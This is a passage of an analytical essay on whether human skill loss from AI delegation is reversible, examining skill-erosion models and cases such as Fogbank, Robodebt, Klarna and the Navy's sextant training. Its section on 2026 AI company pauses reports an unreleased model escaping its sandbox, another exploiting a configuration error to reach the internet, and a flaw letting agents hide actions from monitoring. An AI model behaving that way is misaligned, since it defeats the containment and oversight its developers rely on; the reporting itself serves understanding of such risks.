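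The result changes when she chooses how much to delegate. As her skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, so she delegates more and practises less. There are now two stable end states, one with full skill and no delegation, the other with no skill and full delegation. Between them is a saddle, a point where skill and delegation stay constant if undisturbed, but almost any small disturbance sends them towards one of the two end states. When the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2, the saddle is where her skill is 0.5 and her delegation is one third.

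The saddle sits on a boundary between the two outcomes, like a mountain pass on the ridge between two valleys. Whether a learner keeps or loses her skill depends on which side of the boundary she starts on.

### Why no single share marks the boundary

The boundary is a curve, so the delegation at which a learner crosses it depends on her skill. In a numerical solution with κ at its default value of 3, the boundary is at a delegation of about 0.07 for a learner with a skill of 0.2, and about 0.62 for one with a skill of 0.8. A beginner who delegates a tenth of her work can therefore lose her skill, even though an expert can delegate more than half without losing it.

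Two translators at the same agency might each hand 30 per cent of their contracts to AI. If one has a skill of 0.4, her boundary is about 24 per cent, so she ends up depending on AI completely. If the other has a skill of 0.6, his boundary is about 43 per cent, so he gradually returns to doing all the work himself. The agency would record the same decision share for both, so no value of that share could serve as the threshold.

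Also measuring the staff's average skill may not be enough either. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy more successful colleagues. In this model, adoption depends on the skill of those who still work without AI, because AI users might copy them.

Two offices could each have half their staff using AI and an average skill of 0.5. In the first, AI users have a skill of 0.1 and everyone else has 0.9. In the second, everyone has 0.5. If AI-assisted work is worth as much as unaided work at a skill of 0.6, AI use initially falls in the first office, where unaided staff do better than AI users, and rises in the second, where they do worse. This difference may not last, but Lambiotte shows that populations with the same adoption and average skill can end up in opposite states.

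People may also keep some skill in the lower end state. In one variant of their model, Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's output. If that learning is as strong as forgetting and the AI's skill is 0.8, people who delegate everything keep a skill of 0.4. This variant still has two end states, but the difference in skill between them is smaller.

### How better AI moves the boundary

The boundary moves down as AI improves. An expert with a skill of 0.8 crosses it at 62 per cent delegation when the AI's skill is 0.5, but at 11 per cent when the AI's skill is 0.8. If he delegates 30 per cent of his work, he is safe with the old AI but on course to lose his skill with the new one, without changing how he works.

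A translator's clients may see nothing wrong when she comes to depend on AI. On the model's scale, a learner with a skill of 0.4 has an error score of 0.36. If she ends up depending on an AI with a skill of 0.5, the score is 0.25, so her clients get better translations than when she started. She is worse off only compared with how she would have done with enough practice and no AI, when her error score would have fallen towards zero.

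That comparison holds only if practice alone would eventually make people better than the AI. On tasks where it wouldn't, delegation may never produce worse results. People would still lose the ability to work without AI, which matters if the AI fails or they want to stop using it.

Huang and Vishnoi intend their model to show what kinds of behaviour are possible, and do not claim to have measured any of this. Their worked example of estimating the model's parameters uses invented data. They also tried versions with several skills, uneven AI performance and people who misjudge the AI's quality. The two end states persisted, though the evidence for some versions comes only from simulations.

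A different change to the assumptions can remove the threshold. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because their work becomes more alike. In a simplified version that gives everyone the average skill, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 and doesn't fall back until the benefit drops to 0.325. That gap is much wider than the 0.79 to 0.96 gap in the first section. The paper finds that differences between individuals' skills weaken the trap.

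If the loss of originality outweighs the effect of skill loss, the two states merge and adoption rises and falls smoothly. With the paper's settings, this happens only if the penalty for universal AI use is almost as large as the full value of an expert's work. A threshold is therefore less likely for advertising slogans, which are worth little if they all sound the same, than for invoices.

### The claimed collapse at an AI capability of 0.85

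Park, Kim and Han make a more specific claim in *The enrichment paradox*. They argue that human capability collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert. Their equations resemble those of Huang and Vishnoi:

rate of change of *H* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

rate of change of *D* = *D*(1 − *D*) × [γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

*H* is human capability, *D* is delegation and *K* is AI capability. People learn from the tasks they keep and forget in proportion to what they delegate. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when other people delegate, and δ is the strength of this second effect. α, β and γ set the speed of learning, forgetting and adoption, and ε is a small number that lets people learn something even when they start with no capability.

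One study simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at an AI capability of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. At the steepest point, a rise of 0.01 in AI capability reduced human capability by about 0.12.

Park and colleagues define the threshold as this steepest point. Every declining curve that isn't a straight line has a steepest point, so finding one in all their simulations does not show that a threshold exists. The steepness of the decline is more persuasive, but it comes from the simulation, not the equations. When they solved the equations for people who started with a capability of 0.95 and delegated almost nothing, the people's capability stayed near 1 at every level of AI capability below 1.

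They attribute the difference to chance fluctuations, which push some of the simulated people across the boundary. The people's starting capability may also matter. It is about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. If they had started at 0.95, the steep part of the curve might well have appeared at a higher AI capability.

The average also does not show what happens to individuals. Park and colleagues report that some people in the simulation keep most of their capability while others collapse. An average of 0.59 could come from 59 people with full capability and 41 with none. Each person's loss would then be sudden, even if the average declined gradually.

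Their main test against real data uses 15-year-olds' maths scores from the OECD's PISA tests. With three parameters, their model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. But they use internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and a teenager who is online may be watching football or a maths lesson rather than delegating work. The pandemic and changes to the curriculum could also have lowered scores.

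More seriously, the test uses only the first equation and takes internet adoption as an outside input. The threshold depends on the second equation, in which delegation responds to capability. Without that feedback, the model produces only gradual learning and forgetting, as it did for the translator whose employer fixed her delegation. A good fit therefore can't show that there is a threshold. A smooth S-shaped decline also fits the average score for OECD countries almost as well as the model does. The two differ by 1.7 on a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, which statisticians usually consider too small a gap to decide between models.

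The model's forgetting rates come from the studies of students, doctors and pilots discussed earlier, with one figure for each skill. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence supports the rates but not the threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

The paper's own test results make 0.85 hard to use as a warning. In its table comparing AI models with human experts on general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If 0.85 marked a threshold for society, many professions would have been heading for collapse for more than three years.

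Park and colleagues could reply that a collapse takes time. However, they measure forgetting per session for one skill, per week for another and per month for the rest, so it is unclear how many years the simulation's 200 steps represent. They also note that a lower estimate of GPT-4's result on the American bar exam would reduce its average to 0.83, just below the threshold. A government would find it hard to base a rule on a threshold that an AI system passes or misses depending on which estimate of one exam result is used.

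The equations support the more modest claim that once AI matches the best experts, unaided expertise will survive only where someone has another reason to maintain it. In Park and colleagues' model, the high-skill state disappears when AI capability reaches 1, the level of the best human work. In Lambiotte's model, AI spreads through a population of experts only when AI-assisted work is worth more than theirs. Huang and Vishnoi's boundary falls to zero as the AI approaches perfection. The models agree partly because all three assume that people delegate when AI gives better results, but that assumption is reasonable.

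### How much practice is enough

Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that reserves some tasks for people. With AI capability at 0.90, average human capability was 0.159 without the rule. It was 0.218 when people did 10 per cent of tasks without AI, 0.305 at 20 per cent, 0.418 at 30 per cent and 0.528 at 40 per cent.

Under the 20 per cent quota, people keep less than a third of full capability. Park and colleagues describe this quota as preserving 92 per cent more capability, which is easy to misread as 92 per cent of full capability. They treat 0.5 as the minimum capability for resilience, and only the 40 per cent quota reaches it.

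Unreliable AI has a similar effect in the simulations, because people have to practise when it fails. Raising the share of time when AI is unavailable from zero to 25 per cent increased capability from 0.127 to 0.346. But it is safer for a hospital to schedule its doctors' practice for a quiet time than to wait for a breakdown.

A quota can have its own threshold. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ at 2, the translator's employer might require her to do 20 per cent of contracts herself. If she is already on the path to dependence, she will delegate the other 80 per cent and end up with a skill of 0.11, an improvement that still leaves her trapped.

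If the AI's skill is 0.5 and the employer makes her do more than two-thirds of the contracts herself, her skill eventually rises above the AI's. She then chooses to delegate less, and the employer can drop the quota. If the AI's skill were 0.8, the quota would have to be above 89 per cent. If forgetting were four times weaker, a quota of one third would be enough for the AI with a skill of 0.5. The right quota therefore depends on rates that nobody has measured well, and a quota that is too small may need to stay in place forever.

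Huang and Vishnoi also consider making delegation less attractive, for example by asking people to justify it. In their equations, adding 0.21 to the AI's error score would make people use an AI with a skill of 0.8 as if its skill were only 0.5. The expert's boundary would return from 11 per cent to 62 per cent, and he could keep delegating 30 per cent of his work without losing his skill.

### The way back

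Park and colleagues' equations do not support their claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They estimate that climbing from zero to half of full capability would take about 2,000 units of time after people stopped using AI. Solving the equation with their values gives about 92, because people learn faster as their capability returns. That is less than two years if the unit is a week, and nearly eight if it is a month.

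Eight years would be a practical ratchet for many institutions, but not a strict one. The strict ratchet described in the first section appears only if ε is zero, which means that people who have completely lost a skill can never relearn it, even from books or foreign teachers.

In Lambiotte's model, whether a population can return to unaided work seems to depend more on relearning than on forgetting. Suppose an expert's unaided work is worth £1,000 a week. AI spreads among experts only if AI-assisted work is worth more than that. Once everyone depends on AI, however, people go back to working unaided only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about £320.

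The gap exists because someone who gives up AI at that stage starts with almost no skill. Her work is poor at first, so few colleagues copy her, and she may go back to AI before it improves. Unaided work spreads only if each person who takes it up persuades, on average, more than one other before going back to AI. If people relearn twice as fast, the figure rises from about £320 to £490. How fast they forget doesn't change the figure, because by then they have nothing left to forget. Slower forgetting would only delay that point.

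A temporary change can therefore have a lasting effect. If an AI company offers low prices for a few years and then raises them, people may keep paying because they can no longer work as well without the AI. People in the model change how they work by copying a colleague or, occasionally, by picking one of the two ways at random. The model leaves out a coordinated return, in which a professional body could require all its members to resume a task at the same time so that none of them had to go first.

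### The reversibility threshold for institutions

Nobody has estimated the reversibility threshold mentioned in the first section, beyond which institutions can't justify the cost of rebuilding human capacity. Sahoo proposes the threshold in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* but leaves its value to future research.

Sahoo's simulations nevertheless give a time for crossing the threshold, 15 to 20 years in the main case and 8 to 50 years under other assumptions. The main case assumes that an institution loses up to 8 per cent of its capacity a year through delegation and another 9 per cent through disuse. At the full rate of 17 per cent, it would fall to half its capacity in about four years, a tenth in 12 and a twentieth in 16. The time to cross the threshold therefore depends heavily on where it lies, which nobody knows.

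The equation also has no term for recovery. Each year's capacity is the previous year's, reduced by the effects of delegation and disuse, so it can never rise. If an institution keeps delegating, its capacity must eventually fall below any threshold above zero. Because the ratchet is built into the equation, the simulations can't be evidence that one exists. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full set of reforms, but this equation can't produce a recovery.

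An institution could estimate its own threshold by comparing the cost of rebuilding its human capacity with the most it would pay to be able to manage without AI. Suppose a council has handed its flood forecasting to AI and would pay up to £2 million to be able to forecast without the AI. Rebuilding the team would cost £1 million while five of the old forecasters remain, but £3 million once only two are left. The threshold lies between five forecasters and two, where the cost of rebuilding passes £2 million.

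The threshold can also move in either direction. If the AI improves and the council would now pay only £800,000 to rebuild its team, it has crossed the threshold even though it still employs all five forecasters. If the AI then misses a serious flood and voters are willing to spend £5 million, the council can rebuild the team even if only two forecasters remain.

Sahoo suggests tracking how long policy experts stay in their jobs, how often people challenge AI recommendations, and how much slower human decisions are than the AI's. These figures could show that capacity is falling. To judge whether it has fallen too far, an institution would also need to know how much it would cost to rebuild that capacity and how much people would pay to do so.

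### Slower recovery as a warning

Park and colleagues suggest looking for signs that have preceded abrupt changes in other complex systems, such as slower recovery from small disturbances. A marble in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a tap. In a shallow bowl it takes longer, and on a flat plate it doesn't come back.

Huang and Vishnoi's equations behave this way, with reliance on AI taking longer to fall back as the boundary comes closer. If an expert with nearly full skill briefly delegates a little more than usual, the excess fades at a rate of κ(1 − θₐ)². With κ at 3, half of it disappears in about 0.9 units of time when the AI's skill (θₐ) is 0.5, 5.8 when it is 0.8 and 23 when it is 0.9.

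A translation agency could look for this pattern in how its staff use AI. They might delegate more to it every December, when they are busy, and return to normal in January. If the return takes two weeks one year, three the next and seven the year after, the manager has a reason to test how well they translate without it. The delay alone proves little, since the translators may have chosen to use the AI more because it had improved.

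Watching how quickly skill recovers would be less useful. In this model, someone who is close to perfect improves slowly however weak the AI is, so slow recovery would not distinguish a safe expert from one in danger.

The method would also give poor warning of the collapse that Park and colleagues describe. In their equations, recovery near the high-skill state slows steadily as AI capability approaches 1. It is half as fast at 0.85 as at 0.70, with no abrupt change at 0.85. A regulator who waited until recovery had almost stopped would act well after most of the simulated people had lost their skills.

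Slow recovery also gives no warning of a single large shock. If a company dismisses most of its experts in one afternoon, it may cross the boundary before anyone can measure how it recovers from a disturbance. Fast progress in AI causes a similar problem, because the agency needs data from several Januaries to see a trend, and the boundary could move past its translators after only one.

### The shape of each measure

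How each measure declines depends on what people do when AI improves and whether they keep practising. The table shows the shape of each decline under particular assumptions.

| Measure | Assumption | Shape of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of decisions | People delegate at a set pace, whatever their skill | Continuous and reversible |
| Human share of decisions | People delegate more as AI outperforms them, and lose skill as they do | A jump, with hysteresis |
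| Bargaining leverage | Machines steadily replace workers | Continuous, though workers lose concessions in steps |
| Take-back capacity | People keep a fixed share of the work | Continuous and reversible |
| Take-back capacity | Nobody practises, and relearning costs more than anyone will pay | A practical ratchet |
| Power to reach goals | AI keeps working and serving its users | Little or no decline |
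| Power to reach goals | AI fails after people have lost their skills | A sudden drop |

None of these assumptions produces a strict ratchet. A strict ratchet would require either that people lose every means of relearning, including records and teachers, or that whoever controls the AI be able to permanently stop them from trying.

### Telling a threshold from a smooth decline

An average that falls over many years is consistent with either a threshold or a smooth decline, so researchers need to follow individuals. In the method Huang and Vishnoi describe, researchers would record what share of tasks each person delegates and give everyone randomly chosen tasks to do unaided. The random choice matters because people who choose which tasks to do unaided may pick the easy ones and look more skilled than they are.

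With enough of these results, the researchers could estimate the boundary and predict who will lose skill. Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against the theory if people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary did equally well later, or if better AI did not lower the boundary.

An insurer with 400 new claims handlers could run a simpler test by having a random half work without AI for their first three months, then letting everyone use AI as they like. If erosion is smooth and reversible, the advantage of early practice should fade once both groups work under the same rules. If there is a boundary, early practice should move some handlers to the safe side of it, and the difference between the groups should last or grow.

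The spread of handlers' unaided scores would also help distinguish a smooth decline from a boundary. After two years, a smooth decline would probably leave most scores near the average, whereas a boundary would leave some high, some low and few in between. The insurer would need to test everyone at the start to check whether the two groups already differed when they were hired.

To look for hysteresis, the insurer could charge its departments for using AI, raise the charge in small steps and then lower it again. If departments use AI equally often at the same charge in both directions, there is no sign of hysteresis. If they use it less while the charge is falling than they did at the same charge while it was rising, they may have regained skills while AI was expensive or just got out of the habit. Testing staff without AI would help to tell which.

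To find out whether a loss is a ratchet, which none of these tests would show, the insurer would have to take handlers who had relied on AI for a year and time how long they needed to regain their old unaided scores. The insurer would have lost very little if recovery took three weeks, even if the skills had disappeared suddenly, but few managers would pay for a three-year recovery, even if the skills had faded so slowly that nobody noticed.

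## What happened when people took functions back

Few organisations run experiments like the insurer's, but some have taken back work they had handed to machines or allowed to lapse. If such losses were a strict ratchet, every attempt to reverse them would fail, whereas a practical ratchet would make attempts rare.

### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

A navigator can work out a ship's position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant, noting the exact time and consulting printed tables. Satellite navigation is more accurate and takes almost no effort, and the US Navy gradually stopped teaching the older method. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), a Navy article, says that the programme for training officers at civilian universities dropped it in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. The Maritime Executive says the academy ended its course in 1998. Both dates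 could be right if the academy cut the full course in 1998 and the last few lessons in 2006. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* says the Navy also ended all such training in the fleet in 2006.

The Navy began to reverse its decision within about five years. It resumed training in celestial navigation for ships' navigators in 2011 and for academy students in the summer of 2015, and planned to do the same for enlisted sailors a year later. The Los Angeles Times (2015) attributes this to the growing threat of cyberattacks. An officer who taught at the academy told the newspaper that the Navy had given up celestial navigation because computers are great, but that "there's no backup". Arneson thinks more ordinary failures, such as electrical faults, are likelier than an attack.

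Bringing back celestial navigation took little class time at the Naval Academy. Students get three hours of lessons within an existing course, with homework and tests, and nearly 600 a year also see the method used on summer cruises. The Navy's most senior officer ordered the change, and the Navy added the skill to its manual of what officers must know, which makes it harder for a later commander to drop it quietly. The US Merchant Marine Academy in New York, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, helped the Naval Academy rebuild its course.

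The Navy's ships still navigate by satellite, so it has not taken the function back, but three hours of instruction rebuilt a little of its take-back capacity. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had all once learned to navigate without a flight computer, and most of them made serious errors when they had to do it again. To find out whether its officers would pass the restoration-time test, the Navy would have to switch off a ship's satellite receivers for a few days and check how accurately the officers navigated.

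### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around 1990, when it had enough warheads, and later dismantled the plant. People stopped doing the work without handing it over to a machine, so Fogbank is a test of lost knowledge rather than of delegation.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead and needed Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Only a pilot plant that could make small test quantities remained.

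The agency knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks and had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, it would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material in case Fogbank proved too difficult to make.

All three parts of the plan went wrong. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. Work in the pilot plant stopped for a time when the agency moved the money to other warheads. The agency dropped the substitute at the outset because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment that this assumption is often wrong.

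In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* attributes the problem to a missing impurity, citing an article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal. Engineers had rebuilt the process from historical records and made a purer material than the original. The warhead depended on one of the old impurities, so the engineers had to change the process to put it back.

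GAO puts the overrun at $69 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration spent $22 million solving the production problems and $23 million on the substitute, which it had revived by then. The other $24 million kept a second plant ready while its technicians waited to assemble the warheads. The overrun doesn't include the cost of building the new Fogbank plant, so the full cost of resuming production was higher.

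The agency has denied that it ever lost the knowledge. It says, in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), that it had to create a new production line from scratch and that the departure of experienced staff "did complicate the task". The Center has argued that GAO's findings show terrible management rather than a lack of expertise.

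The dates partly support both sides. GAO points out that the plant opened a year late and the programme finished a year late, which supports the charge of bad management. But the plant started work in about March 2006, and the agency says it has made usable Fogbank since spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took roughly two years of production, about as long as the agency had originally allowed. Better managers could have scheduled those two years, but they would probably still have needed them.

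This case is the closest of the five to a strict ratchet, but the agency still recovered the knowledge. It could draw on a pilot plant, some records, several national laboratories and commercial companies. Its customer also preferred Fogbank to anything new, because Fogbank had worked in past nuclear tests.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used software to claim back welfare payments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The average was roughly $4,000 per person.

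The software spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared it with the income they had reported to the welfare department. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have earned that much while on benefits, and the department demands money back.

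Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. According to a passage of the official report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the software now applied averaging automatically unless people supplied other evidence that the department accepted. Compliance officers used to take part in these reviews, but the department now wanted to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on its side.

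Robodebt was simple arithmetic, and a minister could have ended it in an afternoon without anyone having to relearn anything. It lasted more than four years, even though the Royal Commission found, according to Schneider's summary in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, that it was known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law.

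The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined why nobody stopped the scheme sooner. It listed government lawyers, a tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that did not or could not stop it. Its 57 recommendations suggest where these checks were weak. It recommended that officials finish draft legal advice or record why they haven't, that the body replacing the tribunal publish its important first-instance decisions on social security, and that heads of departments have a legal duty to make sure their staff help the ombudsman.

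The Conversation credits community activists, journalists, political scrutiny and the legal aid system with forcing the change. In November 2019 the government conceded, in a case brought by Victoria Legal Aid, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, says in an overview of the inquiry that the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero. The prime minister apologised that June.

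This case is relevant to leverage and to the authority part of take-back capacity. The department had the authority to switch the scheme off, but the people harmed by the scheme did not. They also had little leverage, because a government loses little when welfare recipients withhold their cooperation. They won because courts and newspapers did not depend on the department. Decision share worked better as a measure here than in most other cases, since anyone tracking the human part in these reviews would have seen it collapse in 2015, when the harm began.

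The Australian Government's *Government Response* promises to put people back at the centre of human services. The commission asked more specifically that, where departments automate decisions, people have a clear way to seek a review, independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and a public body have the power to audit the results. These safeguards would still allow software to make most of a department's decisions. The commission mainly wanted people to be able to find out when the software was wrong and get the error corrected.

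### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant it had developed with OpenAI. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in the first month, which it described as the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna began recruiting people who could work from home, and Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a human.

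Klarna faced few obstacles in returning to human agents. It had used the assistant for little more than a year and had kept employing human agents through other companies. Many people already know how to do customer service, and newcomers can learn it fairly quickly. The main cost was presumably part of the money Klarna had hoped to save.

The assistant kept most of its work, although newspapers treated the announcement as a retreat from AI. Later in 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 human agents. AI's share of the conversations may therefore have kept rising while the company was hiring people. Customers still gained, because someone with a missing refund can now insist on speaking to a person, and a count of conversations would miss that gain. The case shows that decision share can be a poor guide to customers' power to reach their goals.

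### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, two AI companies paused some of their work on AI. These pauses test whether a company will hold back a valuable system while rivals carry on, though they did not return any functions to people.

OpenAI was the first to pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the largest planned training run restarted ten days later.

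In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it also resumed using the models internally, 11 days after the pause began.

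OpenAI spent part of those 11 days using teams of AI agents to test its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. This was probably a better test than people could have run alone. OpenAI's managers still decided when to resume, but they relied on AI for much of the evidence behind that decision.

Outsiders played a smaller part. METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when the findings came out in October.

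On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that no safety incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of safety than it had reached. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the delay. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

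So both companies did something the hammer manufacturer in the first section could not afford to do. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed it, so they show what a company will do under pressure. Anthropic's pause is better evidence that a company will do this voluntarily, but it came less than two weeks after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion. A company with less money might not have risked it.

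A six-week delay is also a modest test. If Anthropic loses customers because of it, its managers may be less willing to delay again, and if a rival overtakes it in that time, they may not get another chance. Amodei doesn't seem to expect rivals to follow voluntarily. UA.News quotes him as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they did not offer a matching delay.

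None of these pauses shows whether either company could manage without AI. Anthropic's staff kept using Claude. OpenAI's staff had to do without some of their models for 11 days, and a record of how much work they did in that time would help measure take-back capacity.

### What made a return easy or hard

How long people had gone without a function was a poor guide to how hard it was to recover. The Navy and the warhead agency each went about ten years without theirs, but the Navy needed a few hours of lessons to recover it, while the agency needed a new plant and eight years. The difference was mainly due to whether anyone else had kept the skill. Midshipmen could learn from people who had never stopped using sextants, but nobody was still making Fogbank.

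People also took less work back from machines that did it well. Robodebt's calculations were worse than those of the officials they replaced, so the government abandoned them. Klarna's assistant was cheap and good enough for many questions, so it kept those, and people took back some of the others. Satellite navigation is better than a sextant in almost every way, and the Navy restored the sextant only as a backup. This pattern fits the assumption, common to the models of skill loss, that people delegate when a machine does the job better. It suggests that if AI surpassed people at most work, people would at best keep a human backup, which they would have to pay for even in years when nothing went wrong.

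In most cases, something obvious also prompted people to take the function back: a threat from hackers, aging warheads, a court case that went badly, customer complaints or a model's escape. Anthropic's delay is the exception, though it followed months of public alarm about AI systems breaking out of their environments. People might never get such a prompt if they lost influence slowly.

### The reversals nobody hears about

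Completed reversals leave traces, such as a new course or a press release, that unattempted ones don't. Suppose 100 organisations have given up a function. Sixty never try to recover it, 30 try and succeed, and ten try and fail. If journalists report half of the successes and a fifth of the failures, readers will find 15 successes and two failures and conclude that reversals work nearly nine times in ten, even though only 30 of the 100 organisations got their function back.

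The record is probably also biased in the opposite direction, because the well-documented returns are likely to have been slower and more expensive than usual. GAO looked closely at Fogbank because Congress was worried about the refurbishment programme, and Australia held an inquiry into Robodebt because it was a scandal. An office that drops a piece of software and goes back to its old forms over a weekend would not get that kind of scrutiny.

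Researchers could avoid both problems by choosing their cases when the work is handed over. A government could list 200 offices as each hands work to AI, then check five years later how many had wanted it back, tried to take it back and succeeded. The offices that wanted the work back but never tried would be the most informative, because a practical ratchet would show up there.

Five cases are also a small sample, and they are easier than the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Each involves one or two organisations in a society where most others worked as before. The Navy could learn from another academy, the warhead agency had laboratories and suppliers, welfare recipients could go to court, and Klarna could hire from a large pool of experienced customer service agents. If everyone had delegated the same work at the same time, those helpers might have needed the same help. No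 case involves an AI system that outperformed people across most functions. The two AI companies come closest, but they paused for days or weeks without giving any work back to people.

### A strict ratchet, a practical one or neither

These cases are evidence against a strict ratchet, at least for functions of this size. People made Fogbank again even though they had lost the experts, the plant and most of the records. A strict ratchet could also arise if whoever controls a system can permanently prevent people from taking it back, but none of the cases tests that. Robodebt comes closest, because the government kept the scheme going for years against opposition. The government had to give way because it did not control the courts, so the case is reassuring only where independent courts survive.

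We don't yet know whether practical ratchets are common. None of the five cases was one, but a list of successful reversals couldn't include any. Fogbank shows how one might arise. The agency spent eight years and a great deal of money because the Navy wanted that specific material in its warheads, and very few customers have as much money or such exact requirements. If the substitute had been ready in 2005, the government might well have given up on Fogbank for good. That would have been a practical ratchet, but probably a harmless one, because the Navy would still have had its warheads.
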